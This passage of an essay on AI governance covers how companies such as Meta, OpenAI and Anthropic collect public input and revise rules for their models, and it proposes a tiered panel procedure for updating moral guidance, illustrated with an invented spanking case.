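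The board's main weakness is that Meta controls the rules. In January 2025 Meta relaxed its hateful conduct policy, and in April the board complained that the company had acted hastily and departed from its usual procedure. A precedent is persuasive only when the policies are similar, so Meta can weaken precedents by rewriting a policy, without asking the board to reconsider them. The board also decides very few disputes. In 2023 it received nearly 400,000 appeals and issued about 50 decisions.

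### Asking the public

AI developers have run several exercises that resemble small assemblies or surveys. The table shows three with a documented effect.

| Exercise | Participants | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 US adults | A research model trained on the public's principles, and later one principle on disability rights for Claude |
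| OpenAI's pilot studies, reported in February 2025 | About 1,000 people | Some edits to its rules for model behavior |
| OpenAI's "collective alignment" survey, 2025 | More than 1,000 people in several countries | Some clarifications in the September 2025 rules |

In the 2023 exercise, participants proposed 1,127 principles and cast 38,252 votes on them. The resulting list overlapped with Anthropic's own principles by about half. A model trained on the public's list was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's and showed less bias on a standard test. However, only one of the public's principles made it into the product.

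OpenAI acknowledged that its pilot studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives. Participants reviewed the model's behavior and proposed rules, so the company had largely set the agenda. A sample of this size, about 1,000 people, is adequate for one country, with a margin of error of about 3 points if the sample is random. If the 1,000 people were split equally among 20 countries, each country would have 50 people and a margin of about 14 points.

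Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes a much larger exercise, in which 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries said what they wanted from AI. Many wanted more time for life outside work. These answers are useful for planning products, but they don't help anyone decide whether a particular moral verdict is outdated.

Public exercises would be more useful for this purpose if developers said beforehand how they would use the results. For example, they could promise to reconsider any rule that 60% of a representative sample rejects, and to publish their reasons if they keep it. Otherwise they can adopt only the suggestions they like, and outsiders can't tell how much the exercise affected their decisions.

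### How OpenAI and Anthropic revise their documents

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and staff from a broad range of departments approve the final version. Most updates start with public feedback, problems found inside the company, changes in safety policy, or new products. OpenAI compares the document to a constitution and the case law interpreting it. The company argues that publishing the rules limits arbitrary change because any change has to be explicit.

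OpenAI dates its revisions. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists four between September 2025 and August 2026:

- **September 12, 2025:** principles for AI agents that act on a user's behalf, and some edits based on public input.
- **October 27, 2025:** more guidance on mental health, and a new section on supporting users' ties to other people.
- **December 18, 2025:** principles for conversations with teenagers.
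- **August 18, 2026:** clearer rules on relationships between teenagers and the assistant, and the removal of outdated guidance for older models.

The removal in August is a simple case of dropping a rule that was no longer needed. For instance, OpenAI had once told its models to show their work before answering a difficult calculation, and newer models learned to do this without being told. Engineers can judge whether an instruction like that is still needed. OpenAI describes the same approval process for deciding how affectionately an AI system may talk to a 15-year-old, which is a moral question on which parents and teenagers might reasonably expect a say.

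No user or outside developer can override the Model Spec's "root" rules, but OpenAI doesn't describe stricter requirements for its own staff to amend them than to amend other rules. New rules also take time to reach the models, because OpenAI usually writes the document to describe behavior up to three months ahead, and training may lag behind it.

Anthropic calls *Claude's Constitution*, dated January 21, 2026, the final authority on its vision for Claude, and aims to keep all other guidance and training consistent with it. The Decoder reports that the company sought feedback from experts in law, philosophy, theology and psychology, and regards the text as a living document. Anthropic also credits several Claude models as contributors in the online version.

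*Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by the blogger thezvi, begins by asking how and when people will amend the document, which is usually the first question about any constitution. National constitutions normally answer this in the text. The US Constitution, for example, requires approval by three-quarters of the states. Both AI companies consult outsiders about their documents but make the final decisions themselves. A dated history lets the public see that a rule changed, which is an advantage over most norm datasets, but it doesn't let them stop the change.

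### Dividing the decision

A company that wants to keep a verdict has a reason to find that opinion hasn't changed. Maintainers can reduce this conflict of interest by having one body measure opinion and another decide what to do about it. In many countries, for example, a statistical office measures inflation and the central bank sets interest rates. For a case repository, an outside survey group could run the drift tests on a fixed schedule and publish the results before anyone at the company sees them.

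Splitting the work also makes false changes rarer and missed changes more common. Suppose a drift test reports a change 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and detects a real change 80% of the time. A panel then reviews each report and, using invented figures, approves 25% of the false ones and 90% of the true ones. Together they make a false change about 1% of the time when nothing has changed, but they miss 28% of real changes, compared with 20% for the test alone. This trade is worthwhile when a false change to a verdict would be dangerous, but not when the verdict is about table manners.

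Maintainers could therefore make some verdicts harder to change than others. Germany's constitution does this with laws. A simple majority can pass most ordinary laws, constitutional amendments need two-thirds of both houses of parliament, and no amendment can touch the principle of human dignity. A repository might have three levels:

| Level | Example | What changes the guidance |
|---|---|---|
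| Customs | Using headphones at a family dinner | New ratings alone |
| Contested conduct | Posting a friend's photo without asking | New ratings, plus approval by a panel |
| Basic protections | Refusing to rent to someone because of race | A large panel majority with written reasons, never ratings alone |

The levels apply only to guidance. If most people came to approve of racial discrimination by landlords, the record should show this immediately, but the guidance would stay the same. Hiding the change would make the record false and might delay a response.

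Deciding which verdicts deserve protection is difficult. In 1950, many panels would have treated the condemnation of homosexuality as a basic safeguard for the family. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations had adopted two years earlier, doesn't mention sexual orientation. Protection is easier to justify for verdicts against harming other people than for verdicts that restrict what people do with their own lives. That distinction would have excluded the 1950 verdict, although the verdict's defenders would have said that homosexuality did harm others. Verdicts at the highest level should also remain open to change, because a protected verdict may turn out to be wrong.

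### One verdict from start to finish

Suppose an AI parenting assistant in the United States uses a repository that includes a case in which a parent spanks a six-year-old for running into the road. The case is difficult because the main person affected is a child, and surveys of adults leave children out. Spanking is legal for parents throughout the US, but the American Academy of Pediatrics has strongly advised against it since 2018. Sweden banned it in 1979. The share of Swedes who thought physical punishment was necessary fell from about half in the 1960s to about one in ten by the mid-1990s, although support was already falling before the ban.

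In this invented example, 100 of 143 US raters called the act acceptable in 2016, and the repository used "acceptable" as both its record and its guidance. Its review goes as follows:

1. **Measurement.** In 2026 an outside survey group puts the same description to 143 new raters, and 79 of them call the act acceptable. Acceptance has fallen from 70% to 55% (z = 2.6), while the control cases have barely moved. The maintainers change the record to "divided" that week.
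2. **Referral.** Because the act involves hitting a child, the guidance belongs to the highest level. The new ratings open a review but can't settle it. A pediatricians' group or a parents' group could also have requested one, even if opinion hadn't moved.
3. **Hearing.** Fifteen adults chosen by lot examine the ratings and the reasons behind them. They hear from a pediatrician, parents who defend spanking, adults whose parents spanked them, and an advocate who speaks for children.
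4. **Decision.** Changing the guidance takes ten votes, and eleven members vote for a change. The assistant will now advise against spanking and suggest other ways to teach the child about traffic. If the parent asks what others think, it will say that the public is divided and the practice is legal.
5. **Appeal.** The panel publishes its reasons along with those of the four dissenters. For 60 days, anyone can ask a second panel to reopen the case because of a procedural error or important new evidence.

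If acceptance climbs back to 70% in 2028, the maintainers will change the record again, but the guidance will stay the same until another panel reviews it. The assistant could then advise against something that most people accept. Guidance is kept separate from the record so that this can happen, but it is also what critics will dislike most about the separation. Parents who spank could say that fifteen strangers had overruled the public, while children's advocates could say that a child's protection from violence should never have depended on ten votes among adults. Both groups could object to whoever put the case in the highest level, because that choice made the ratings much less important.

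Developers already face such objections. *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’* (Sibarium, 2026), published in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, discusses the ethicists who shape Claude's values. A careful procedure probably won't reassure critics who distrust those ethicists if the company chooses all the participants. A randomly selected panel would answer some of this criticism. But an American panel has no obvious authority over users in Sweden or Nigeria, and a worldwide panel might impose a foreign majority's views on users in both countries.

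Developers could avoid some of these disputes by letting users choose whose verdicts their assistant follows. This would work well enough for wedding invitations, where a host and a guest can each get advice that suits their own community. It would work badly for spanking, because the parent would make a choice that affects the child without the child having a say.
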